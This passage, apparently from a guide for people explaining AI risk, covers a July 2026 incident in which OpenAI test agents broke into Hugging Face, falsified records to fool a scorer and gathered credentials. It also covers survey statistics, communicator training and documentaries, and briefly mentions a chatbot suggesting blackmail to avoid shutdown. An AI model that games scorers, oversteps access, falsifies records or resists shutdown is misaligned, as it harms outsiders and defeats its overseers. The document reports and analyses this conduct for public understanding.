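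OpenAI's technical report emphasizes agents looking for solutions online more than METR's report does. METR's outside investigation is probably more reliable on this point, since it drew on about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI agrees that many agents kept attacking after they had the right answers. But the investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

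In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach warns that plain language can make an inaccurate report easier to read without making it accurate. He recommends dated corrections over silent changes. A speaker who still says the AI "stole the answers" is repeating what people thought in July.

Speakers should mention that many agents recognised they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then noted that it still needed a solution. These agents apparently understood what was meant and carried on anyway, so speakers can cite them when people raise the common objection that a truly intelligent system would understand what we meant.

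### From a break-in to extinction

The incident is good evidence that AI agents can pursue a score against their developer's intentions, work together to do it and harm outsiders along the way. It is not evidence that they wanted to kill anyone or take power. In a summary published under the same title as the full report, Greenblatt (2026) notes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They put a lot of effort into falsifying their own records, but they did it to fool the automated scorer. A small minority of agents refused to take part. Of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

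The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover three questions that matter a great deal for extinction risk: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. Fortune (2026) provides some other evidence on the first question, reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often in METR's tests that METR could not confidently measure its abilities.

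OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" in its public summary and an "outlier scenario" in its technical report. It has a commercial interest in the second description, but also some evidence for it. When OpenAI later reran the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring about today's products, but less so about future models, which companies will also test before adding all the protections.

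Some commentators deny that alignment was the main problem. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident a systems problem first, and Küsters argues that the risk comes from how much freedom people give a model. They have a point, because better isolation would have prevented the break-in. But the agents would still have been trying to cheat within their isolated environment, and developers need strong isolation mainly because they can't rely on the agents.

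### Four claims behind existential risk

The usual argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe has four steps:

1. People build very capable AI.
2. It has aims that conflict with ours.
3. It can act on them.
4. People fail to stop it.

Setting out the steps of the argument separately lets a listener say which one they doubt. More evidence for the fourth step won't persuade someone who doubts the first.

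Critics of the first claim include Prescod-Weinstein, who thinks superintelligence is not coming, and LeCun, who has long argued that language models are the wrong design for human-level intelligence. A speaker can reply with evidence of how much AI already does in AI research, but this does not settle how far progress will go.

The second claim does not require the AI to hate anyone. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so systems with very different aims might all seek power, an idea called *instrumental convergence*. In a small example from July, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might help the group.

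The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the idea with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that a system with randomly chosen desires would tend to protect those desires and keep its options open, but he found no general tendency to acquire resources. He concluded that the argument gives at best weak support for expecting catastrophe. Other critics expect language models to be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Greg Kestin suggested to Soares, at the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, that such models may be better at interpreting human goals and values. That may be true, but events in July showed that a model can interpret a rule correctly and still break it.

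Many people find the third claim the hardest to believe, because a chatbot has no body. The standard answer is that an AI system could act through computers, money and people. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the research organisation RAND examined how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or changes to the climate. They found that causing extinction in any of these ways would be immensely difficult, but they couldn't rule it out. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people can limit how much power they give to AI. Existential risk also includes permanent loss of control, which would not require killing everyone.

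The events of July provide evidence for both sides of the fourth claim. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. The alert that led OpenAI to investigate came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. On the other hand, Hugging Face had cut the agents off itself, and OpenAI shut down the main model within a week of the alert. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. Pessimists can reply that these agents were hardly trying to hide from people. A more capable system might try, and a company that relied on it for most of its work might hesitate to switch it off.

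Small differences at each step lead to large differences in the result. The table shows three invented people. Each percentage applies only if the earlier claims have come true.

| Claim | Alarmed | Undecided | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| People build very capable AI | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| It has aims that conflict with ours | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| It can act on them | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| People fail to stop it | 90% | 50% | 30% |
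| All four (multiplied together) | 66% | 8% | 0.9% |

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith divided the argument into six claims and multiplied their probabilities. He estimated the risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and later raised this to more than 10 per cent. The method can mislead. Adding steps tends to lower the result, because people rarely give any step a probability close to 100 per cent. People also forget that the steps are connected. An AI system capable enough to act on its aims would probably also be harder to stop, so the probability given to the last step should be higher than it would be for an ordinary system.

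### Loss of control and deliberate misuse

The four claims describe *loss of control*, in which an AI system does something that nobody intended. In *deliberate misuse*, a person uses AI to cause harm, and the AI may do exactly what its user wants. For example, a chatbot that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon is aligned with the terrorist's intentions.

Speakers should distinguish misuse from loss of control because the remedies differ. Companies can limit misuse by refusing dangerous requests and checking who has access, but neither would have stopped the July attack, which no human directed. Better alignment with the user's wishes would not stop the terrorist and might even make the attack easier. Since many worried listeners already have misuse in mind, a speaker who means loss of control has to say so.

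The same abilities can serve both. OpenAI warns that other people may soon deliberately use comparable systems to carry out attacks. People could also lose control more slowly, by handing over more and more decisions to AI because it makes them more cheaply, until they can no longer take those decisions back. This can happen without a break-in, and perhaps without an AI system that has hostile aims, so the four claims don't fully cover it.

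### Reporting probabilities

Journalists often quote a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 1,321 of them answered a question about the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

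Nine invented answers give the same two figures: 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 80 per cent. The median is the middle answer, 5. The mean is the total divided by nine, or 146 ÷ 9 = 16.2. Without the answer of 80, the mean would fall to about 8 but the median only to 4. A few high answers can therefore raise the mean a long way, even if most answers are low.

An accurate report would be: "Half of the researchers who answered put the chance at 5 per cent or less, but some gave much higher figures, so the average was 16 per cent." "Scientists see a 16 per cent chance of extinction" is wrong because it presents the average as a shared view and leaves out disempowerment. "Most experts dismiss the risk" is also wrong, because one chance in twenty is far more than any regulator would accept from a nuclear power station.

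Wording matters for experts too. In the same survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked another group of the researchers how likely it was that human *inability to control* AI would cause the same outcome. The median was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for AI causing the outcome in any way, even though a specific cause can't be more likely than all the causes combined. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the next. Even so, these figures are plainly not the result of careful calculation.

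The results also depend on who answers. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more or less willing to respond than the others. Knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects on society. The Harvard audience, who had chosen to attend a talk on whether AI would kill everyone, gave a median estimate of about 50 per cent before the talk began. They answered a slightly different question, based on the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

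They also chose from ranges, and the analysis replaced each range with its midpoint. Someone who thought the risk was exactly 5 per cent, the researchers' median, had to choose "5–20%" and was counted as 12.5 per cent. Comparing the two surveys' figures directly would exaggerate how far such people differ from the researchers' median.

The 2023 figures need a date beside them, particularly since a follow-up survey came out in September 2026. Anyone comparing the two surveys should check that the question, time limit and kind of researchers surveyed are the same before saying experts have changed their minds.

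### Does human-like language change people's views?

Critics of AI reporting often object to *anthropomorphic language*, words that describe a machine as if it had human thoughts, wishes or feelings. They argue that it leads people to overestimate what AI can do. Few researchers had tested this before Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*

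Americans on Prolific read packets of seven or eight pages, made from news articles, press releases and other explanatory texts. Some packets were about language models and others about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on sites such as Netflix. Each came in two versions, one of them anthropomorphic. In the anthropomorphic version, participants read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other they read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The anthropomorphic version described a recommendation system as a "smart engine", and the other described it as a "complex set of algorithms" that companies use.

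A fifth packet, which the researchers called "Doomsday", contained extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. They included it to check whether one reading session could change views at all. The researchers paid 900 people to take part and kept the 815 who passed a reading test, including 97 who read the Doomsday packet. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing, AI's effect on society and who is responsible when AI causes harm.

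Changing the language made little or no difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured "no effect" on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was also inconclusive.

The Doomsday packet made people more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence for these changes with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Their results were about 147,000 times as likely if the packet had changed views of AI's effect on society as if it had not, and about 37 times as likely for confidence in safety testing. The result for loss of control was inconclusive, so the study doesn't confirm some campaigners' assumption that alarming articles teach people about it.

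The result for safety testing is weaker than it looks, because some of the change may have come from the questions. Participants answered different questions on that subject before and after reading, always in the same order, and no comparison group that read something neutral was analyzed the same way. This matters less for the main comparison, because readers of both versions got the same questions.

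The experiment also measured effects only right after one session, and years of headlines might have more effect. Its packets didn't include the strongest language that people use about AI, such as claims that a model schemes or wants to survive. Accuracy is therefore a better reason than persuasion for communicators to avoid human-like words, since there's little evidence so far that avoiding them changes anyone's opinion.

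### "Wanted to", "was trained such that" and "did"

The July incident shows how much depends on the verb.

| Wording | What it conveys | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| "The model wanted to fool the scorer" | One aim that explains many separate actions | The training, the developer, and doubt about whether a model can want anything |
| "The model was trained such that it cheats" | A cause that developers might be able to change | Who trained it, and how uncertain the cause is |
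| "The model broke into Hugging Face" | An event that outsiders can check | Why it happened |

"Wanted to" is a useful shorthand when it helps people predict what a system will do next. It helped in July, because agents that were trying to fool the scorer kept going after they had the right answers. The phrase can mislead when listeners add feelings, or a desire that outlasts the task. Haldar agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went too far when he described agents as "giddy with excitement". The agents wrote messages full of capital letters and exclamation marks, and a speaker can say so without claiming that they felt anything.

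"Was trained such that" sounds the most scientific, but it can be the strongest claim. OpenAI says only that training may have contributed, and METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose. The passive also leaves out who was responsible, while "OpenAI's training rewarded similar cheating" is shorter and names the company.

The safest headline says only what the AI did, but readers may then supply a motive from films. Astral Codex Ten contrasts OpenAI's first headline, about two companies partnering to address a security incident, with the BBC's, which said that OpenAI's AI "went rogue". The first hides that AI agents did anything, and the second suggests a rebellion. It works best to say what the AI did, what aim its reasoning stated, and what its training rewarded: "OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test. In their written reasoning, the most common aim was to learn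 how to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI's training had rewarded similar cheating."

### Analogies

The story of a genie who grants a wish so literally that the wisher regrets it illustrates why it is hard to state a goal precisely. It was a better analogy when AI systems could not follow ordinary speech. Today's models usually understand what people mean, and the July agents knew the rules. In the story, the fault also lies with the person who worded the wish, so listeners may conclude that better instructions would solve the problem.

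Comparing AI to a child conveys that its behaviour comes from training and that training can go wrong. A child who gets praise for a tidy room may learn to push everything under the bed, which is a simple example of reward hacking. But children inherit human needs and feelings, and most grow up to care about other people, though no one knows quite how. The comparison may therefore suggest that patience and good parenting are enough to align an AI.

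Speakers who call AI a new species usually want to explain the third and fourth claims. Humans have driven other animals to extinction without hating them, mostly by using their land for other things, so the comparison shows how a more capable group can be dangerous through indifference. But like the comparison with evolution, it also suggests that AI systems want to survive, and so assumes much of what the speaker has to prove.

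Bostrom's paperclip maker is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and that turns the whole world, including us, into them. It is the best of the four at showing that a harmless goal can lead to disaster without malice. But it sounds ridiculous to many people, who may object that nobody would build such a machine or that it would know better. It also skips the third and fourth claims by assuming that the machine can do all this and that nobody stops it.

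For most audiences, the boat followed by the July break-in now works better than the paperclip maker. Both are real cases in which an AI system pursued a score at the expense of what its designers wanted. The speaker still has to argue for the remaining steps to extinction, but audiences are less likely to mistake those steps for part of the story when the story is true.

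## Training researchers, creators and journalists

Several programmes now train researchers, creators and journalists to explain transformative AI, often under pressure and to people who didn't ask for an explanation. Organisations worried about AI risk pay for much of the training of creators and journalists, and this funding has started a public dispute. The evidence that training improves communication is weaker than the programmes' own accounts suggest.

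### Courses for researchers

Researchers know the subject and mostly have to learn what to leave out. *Scientists need to become better communicators*, by Rubega and Capers, describes courses that last from a few hours to several months and include storytelling, improvisation and mock interviews with journalists.

One example of a short programme is a free course for wildfire experts, held in the autumn of 2026 by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and COMPASS, an organisation that trains scientists to communicate. According to FAS's *Narratives that Ignite Change Media Training for Wildfire Experts*, participants meet online once a week for seven weeks. Five one-hour sessions cover subjects such as new media, risk communication and refining a message, and include questions and answers with journalists. In the last two weeks, participants get feedback in small groups. The course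 is for early- and mid-career experts who have little media experience and can talk about fire in a particular place. FAS explains that reporters on a deadline may keep turning to the same sources.

The same is probably true of AI. A national newspaper can call Geoffrey Hinton, but a reporter in Ohio covering a new data centre or a school's chatbot may not know anyone nearby who studies AI. A course like this one would suit AI researchers at regional universities, though they would need more practice than wildfire experts do at describing a danger their audience has never seen.

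Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the research group Palisade, taught himself to explain AI risk by talking to strangers in bars, airports and taxis. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports him telling a group of creators that nobody outside the field understands "recursive self-improvement" or "mesa-optimizers" (AI systems that develop goals of their own during training). Ladish now tells strangers that he thinks we might all die, and they ask to hear more. His advice on jargon is sound, but his blunt opening works partly because a stranger in a bar can ask follow-up questions, while a television clip may end after the first sentence.

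### The Frame Fellowship

Online creators may know little about AI, but they have audiences that campaigners want to reach. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one video it paid a creator to make drew 1.6 million.

The Frame Fellowship in San Francisco trains such creators. Manifund, a funding platform, presents it jointly with two other groups, and ControlAI is a partner. A listing for the first round, *The Frame Fellowship*, advertised flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production resources, but one accepted fellow still tried to raise money for travel and living costs.

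The first cohort ran for eight weeks from January to March 2026. Frame chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants and gave them studio space and mentors, including Rob Miles, who has made videos about AI safety for years, and Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species. Fellows had to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society, but they could choose which effects to cover. Most were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. Janet Oganah, whose TikTok audience is about 70 per cent women, talks about AI mainly in terms of work and jobs.

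Fellows told Frame that eight weeks was too short, so the second cohort ran for ten, from 7 September to 15 November. Frame picked 14 people from hundreds of applicants. It looked for communication skill, drive, expertise, previous involvement in AI safety and a distinctive style, and considered how much each would gain from being in San Francisco. The new fellows included a former CNBC correspondent, a video journalist who had worked for the BBC and CNN, and a campaign strategist from Irreplaceable, the group that wants to halt frontier AI development. Frame divided them into two tracks. Six planned to work with an outside organisation, such as the Center for AI Safety, while most of the others were developing their own channels or shows.

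Frame says the first cohort made more than 260 pieces of content, with an estimated seven million views in eight weeks. That is an average of about 27,000 views each, but views probably varied widely. One fellow, Mateus De Sousa, reportedly went from 20,000 to 200,000 views per video, and 35 videos with 200,000 views each would account for the entire seven million. Frame also says that 60 per cent of fellows later received money or work from organisations such as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation.

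Creators can get more views without helping anyone understand AI better. At the first cohort's closing event, Spartz described a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and it then got 10 million views. The new title may have been faithful to the paper, but a trainee could easily conclude that they should always look for the most frightening detail.

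Other funders support creators without running a residential course. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* seeks people who already have a following or a strong idea for reaching new audiences. By April 2026, it had funded 30 projects.

### The Tarbell Fellowship

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit founded in 2022, trains both reporters and subject experts who want to become reporters. Its *Fellowship* describes the programme for 2027–28. Fellows spend the summer on a full-time remote course in AI and journalism, with guest lectures and graded assignments, and then attend a week-long summit. From September to May they work as reporters in a newsroom. Past hosts include CBS News, *Time* and *MIT Technology Review*. Tarbell pays fellows $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows with at least seven years' experience.

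Tarbell gives applicants a work test and an interview, and then the newsrooms interview them. The newsroom placement is probably the most valuable part of the training, since an editor on deadline will quickly point out what is unclear.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several Tarbell fellows have interviewed, writes in Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* that they have read the paper, ask critical questions and make fewer factual errors than most journalists he deals with. He adds that he doesn't mean they share his opinions. His praise is more specific than most testimonials, but he wrote it to explain why he was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell.

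### Preparing for an interview

A researcher who gets a call from a reporter should first ask what the story is about, whether the interview is live, and what the deadline is. Even an hour is usually enough to prepare.

A good first step is to choose one main point that a listener should still remember the next day. Many courses teach the *Message Box*, a one-page worksheet from COMPASS. The researcher writes the issue in the middle and, around it, the problem, why this audience should care, what people could do, and what they would gain. The answers for a parents' group will differ from those for a Senate committee.

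The next step is to write the sentence you would most like to see in print. It should be short and make sense on its own. "Companies are building AI systems that they can't yet reliably control" would work. It includes the qualifications "yet" and "reliably" because a reporter may well drop a qualification that comes in a later sentence. If the sentence would embarrass you as a headline next to your photograph, it needs rewriting.

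The next step is to prepare for the hardest objection, preferably with a colleague who interrupts. Someone who warns about extinction may be told that such talk is hype and helps AI companies sell their products. It is best to concede what is true, for example by saying, "Some companies do gain by making their products sound powerful, so look at what outside investigators found." A researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated should prepare just as carefully for a question about the break-in at Hugging Face.

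People explaining AI to the public should also decide how to state uncertainty. They should say once, clearly, what they don't know, because adding "potentially" to every sentence doesn't distinguish "we don't know whether this will happen" from "we don't know when". If they give a probability, they should also say what outcome it covers.

Interviewees should agree on terms with a reporter before saying anything sensitive. *On the record* means that the reporter can quote them by name. *On background* usually means that the reporter can use what they say but will identify them only in an agreed way, such as "a researcher at an AI company". *Off the record* usually means that the reporter won't publish what they say, but may try to confirm it elsewhere. Newsrooms define the last two terms differently, so interviewees should ask what the reporter means by them. They can't count on taking a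 remark off the record after making it.

Researchers who find an error in an article should write to the reporter the same day with the sentence, the correct version and their evidence. Newsrooms often publish their rules on corrections. Mother Jones' *Editorial Standards and Practices*, for instance, commits its journalists to correcting substantive errors publicly and gives an address for complaints. Researchers should request corrections only for factual mistakes, not because a fair article emphasises a point they find minor. They should also request one when the error makes their own case look stronger.

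### Answering "Will AI kill us all?"

Suppose a television reporter puts this question to a researcher who thinks extinction is unlikely but worth taking seriously. A poor answer might be:

> "That depends what you mean by AI, and on takeoff speeds, which we don't really understand. There's a lot of work on mesa-optimisers. Some people say 5 per cent and some say 90. I don't want to be alarmist, and I'm personally quite optimistic. But yes, it could kill everyone."

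A better one would be:

> "I don't know, and neither does anyone else. I think it's unlikely, but not so unlikely that we can ignore it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, though no human had told them to. They weren't trying to hurt anyone, and I don't think today's AI could wipe us out. But companies are building AI systems they can't yet reliably control. I'd like governments to put independent inspectors inside those companies."

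The researcher avoids the question for most of the first answer, and the clearest sentence is the last. A producer who kept only that sentence would broadcast "it could kill everyone" from someone who is quite optimistic. The researcher could hardly ask for a correction, because the quotation would be accurate. The researcher also uses two terms that most viewers won't know and gives two numbers without explaining what they measure.

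The second answer takes little more than half a minute and responds to the question at once. It describes a real event, explains what the event doesn't show, and includes the sentence the researcher prepared. The researcher's view and its qualification are in one sentence, which makes them harder to separate. The answer ends with an action people could support, because frightening messages tend to work better when they include one. The request for inspectors fits the example, but a good reporter might notice that a demand for safety tests before release would not, because the July break-in happened during a company's own tests.

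The same structure works for people with other views. Someone who thinks extinction is likely should say so in the second sentence, as Nate Soares of MIRI recommends, instead of giving a milder opinion than they hold. A sceptic could begin, "No, I don't think so, and I'm more worried about what people will do with it."

### Whether training works

*Assessment by Audiences Shows Little Effect of Science Communication Training* (Rubega, Burgio and colleagues, 2020) reports the most careful test, an evaluation of the researchers' own course at the University of Connecticut. Over three years, 29 trainees, nearly all graduate students in science, took the 15-week course. Journalism students interviewed each trainee twice on video and wrote news stories from the interviews, and the class then discussed what had gone wrong. The researchers matched each trainee with a similar student who didn't take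 the course.

Before and after the course, trainees and controls had up to three minutes on camera to answer the question "How does the scientific process work?" Undergraduates then rated the videos from 1 to 7 for clarity, engagement and credibility. Each undergraduate saw only one video, so none could tell that a speaker was supposed to have improved.

Trainees' scores rose by about 0.2 to 0.25 points, but the controls' scores rose too, and the difference between the two groups was indistinguishable from zero. Trainees also rated themselves higher than the audience did.

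| Quality (median score out of 7) | Trainees judging themselves | Audience judging trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 5.60 | 4.76 |
| Engagement | 5.37 | 3.40 |
| Credibility | 5.95 | 4.30 |

The gap in the table is suggestive, but trainees and audience answered different questions. Trainees rated their confidence in tasks such as engaging a public audience, and the researchers converted their answers to the same scale as the audience's. Rubega and colleagues conclude that trainees overestimate how much they have improved. The data don't establish this, because the researchers didn't ask trainees to rate themselves before the course.

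The study could have missed a small benefit from training, because it had 29 pairs of students and its audiences disagreed widely about every speaker. It also tested short speeches on an abstract subject, which is a different task from an interview about one's own research. In UConn Today's *Testing the Success of Their Communication Class, Scientists are Surprised*, Rubega says that the students clearly learned what good communication looks like, which isn't the same as being able to do it.

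Capers, Oeldorf-Hirsch and colleagues, in *What Did They Learn?*, looked for changes that the audience had missed. Trainees' use of jargon fell from 4.7 times per talk before the course to 3.3 after it, while the control group's hardly changed. The evidence for this drop is thin, because the researchers used a one-sided test and the result would have just missed the usual significance threshold on the more common two-sided test. Trainees also replaced some of the jargon with other uncommon words. They were not clearly more likely to use a story or analogy, although the course had covered both at length and audiences found talks with them easier to understand.

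The most useful finding is that trainees appeared to make up their answers on the spot, even though they had known all semester that they would have to answer the same question again. This astonished their teachers. Capers and colleagues suspect that the trainees confused understanding the techniques with being able to use them. If so, a programme might get better results by making people prepare for every interview than by teaching them more about communication. Audiences also gave lower marks to speakers who paused and stuttered a lot, and higher marks to those who smiled and varied their tone. These are only correlations, and smiling would be out of place in an answer about human extinction.

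*Speaking about science*, by Clarkson, Houghton and colleagues, seems to contradict the Connecticut result. It assessed Engage, a programme that graduate students run at the University of Washington, and both the trainees and outside reviewers saw an improvement in the trainees' talks. But the study compared trainees only with themselves before the course. A similar comparison in Connecticut would also have found an improvement, and only the untrained students' scores showed that the course might not have caused it. The Washington reviewers also assessed whether speakers used effective techniques, and a speaker can use more of these without the audience noticing much difference.

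The same problem affects Frame's results. One fellow was completely sure she would have made about 5 per cent of the progress without the programme, but she can't know that. Frame selects talented, driven people, and many might have grown quickly anyway. De Sousa's tenfold rise could have come from the mentors, the money, two months of full-time work, or a summer's worth of interest in AI arriving early.

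Frame could find out fairly cheaply. It has far more good applicants than places, so it could fill its last few places by lottery from a shortlist and follow everyone on that list for a year. It could then show their videos to people who don't know who took part, and test what those viewers learned. To test whether its fellows are as accurate as Hobbhahn says, Tarbell could ask scientists to check articles by fellows and by other reporters at the same newspapers, with the names removed.

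### The dispute over money

Most of Tarbell's known funding comes from donors who worry about AI risk. Manifund's database records $26 million between 2022 and 2026. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker founded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave 89 per cent of it, and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype, gave 8 per cent. The Future of Life Institute gave $150,000, less than 1 per cent. The database may be incomplete. *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, from the hostile partisan newsletter Amuse on X, says that Tarbell lists another foundation, Longview Philanthropy, among its million-dollar donors, but Longview is not among the largest funders in the database.

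Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Much of what Tarbell's fellows write is about Anthropic's competitors, so critics can point to the two men's financial interest as well as their beliefs.

The dispute became public through an NBC News story in October 2025 about OpenAI's legal threats against non-profits that had criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC because a Tarbell fellow had written the story and the Future of Life Institute, one of the non-profits in it, was a Tarbell donor. NBC then added a disclosure. The institute's gift was small, but readers should have known about it from the start because the story was partly about the institute.

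Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that the centre never directs coverage, assignments or angles, and that OpenAI was attacking the reporting without addressing its findings. People at several host newsrooms said fellows answer to the newsrooms' own editors. Tani, whose outlet, Semafor, had briefly hosted a fellow, found that fellows had produced real scoops, some favourable to AI and some critical of Anthropic. He still thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by a group with a point of view.

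Critics have pointed to the subjects the fellows cover and the timing of their articles. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. But it didn't compare them with articles by other AI reporters, who also often write about deepfakes, chatbots and data centres. Amuse on X suggests a coordinated campaign because four fellows published articles about the troubles of Nvidia's chief executive on the same day in November 2026. The story was major news at the time, so the timing alone is weak evidence of coordination.

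Downes, who writes about education and media, has a better argument. He says Tarbell has already used its influence by choosing the fellows, whatever happens afterwards. A firewall around the articles doesn't prevent this. Tarbell says it selects for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideology, and the newsrooms also have a say through their own interviews. But people who apply for a fellowship on AI probably consider the subject more important than most reporters do.

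The money also affects how many reporters cover AI. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs, and an editor who had to pay that salary might have chosen a courts reporter instead. Donors who want more scrutiny of AI companies can get it by paying for reporters, without ever seeing a draft, and their influence is growing. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Tarbell pledged to spend $10 million by the end of 2027, with grants going directly to newsrooms.

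AI companies pay for journalism too. In September, OpenAI (2026) announced a programme of tools and training for journalists, starting with students at the City University of New York and Northwestern University. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) discloses that OpenAI has a licensing agreement with Axios and helps pay for Axios' expansion into new cities. The Pulitzer Center notes that critics have called earlier funding and training from technology companies "philanthrocapitalism". OpenAI's conflict of interest is more direct than Coefficient Giving's, because the newsrooms it funds have to report on it.

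Newsrooms short of cash are unlikely to refuse all of this, so disclosure matters. Mother Jones accepts donations for coverage of broad subjects but keeps control of that coverage, and expects journalists to disclose any reasonably perceived conflict in the story. For Tarbell's fellows, that could mean a line under every article naming the centre and its largest donor, with a further note whenever a donor appears in the story. Funders are also responsible for managing conflicts, and Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders* describes a free toolkit to help them do so while protecting editorial independence.

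Creators have attracted less of this criticism than Tarbell's reporters, although they are probably more exposed to pressure. Sponsored creators don't necessarily adopt the sponsor's views. Hank Green, who made a paid video with ControlAI for his science channel, says he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us". But Green has millions of viewers and can afford to lose a sponsor. A new Frame fellow with 5,000 followers may depend on the same few organisations for the next contract, and usually has no editor to object when a video goes too far.

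## Making documentaries and online video

A documentary gives experts far more time than a television interview does, but the film-maker still decides who appears, in what order, and how the story ends. Three feature documentaries from 2026 handled these choices very differently. Online video makers face the same choices with less money and time. Some publish their costs and viewing figures, so readers can estimate the cost of each minute people spend watching.

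### Whose story to tell

The best known of the three is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. Roher, who had won an Oscar for *Navalny*, at first turned the producers down but later became the film's narrator and main character, an expectant father who wants to know what kind of world his child will live in. In *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, written for the Sundance festival, Silverstein (2026) quotes him calling the documentary "really a film about my family".

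Roher asks his interviewees whether they would have a child now. Eliezer Yudkowsky says he won't as things stand, while Dario Amodei advises people to do whatever they would have done anyway. Sam Altman says, "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March." Specialists can't easily use jargon to evade the question, and viewers don't need technical knowledge to understand the answers.

These answers are weaker evidence about the risk than they seem. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe might still want a child, and Altman's calm may come more from his temperament or his job than from any estimate. An interviewer could follow up by asking which outcome the person has in mind and how likely they think it is.

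A narrator who is learning as he goes will also get things wrong on screen. The blogger thezvi, who takes extinction seriously and raves about the film in *Movie Review*, thinks the optimists fool Roher for a while but likes that Roher doesn't hide how easily the last speaker sways him. Nonfics' *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) calls most first-person films about public issues self-centred and this one an exception. Viewers may share the narrator's confusion and never get past it. LiFO's *Το The AI Doc βγαίνει στις αίθουσες* (2026), a Greek report on the film's reception, says The New York Times found the film often interesting but ultimately more confusing than clarifying.

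### Which experts to include

Roher and Tyrell interviewed more than 40 people, after their team had held preliminary interviews with about 140. They range from people who expect catastrophe, like Yudkowsky, to enthusiasts like the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who think talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms, also appear in the film, as do the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Silverstein reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg declined, but Tallerico (2026) writes in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* that Musk agreed and never showed up.

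Getting the chief executives on camera was an achievement, and The New York Times's reviewer thought their interviews were the most interesting part of the film. itzine's *The AI Doc обещает разобрать ИИ* (2026), a hostile Russian review, complains that Roher's questions to them were too simple, given the news about AI companies' military work and users' privacy. A director who spends much of an hour-long interview with a chief executive on fatherhood may not have time to ask about military contracts.

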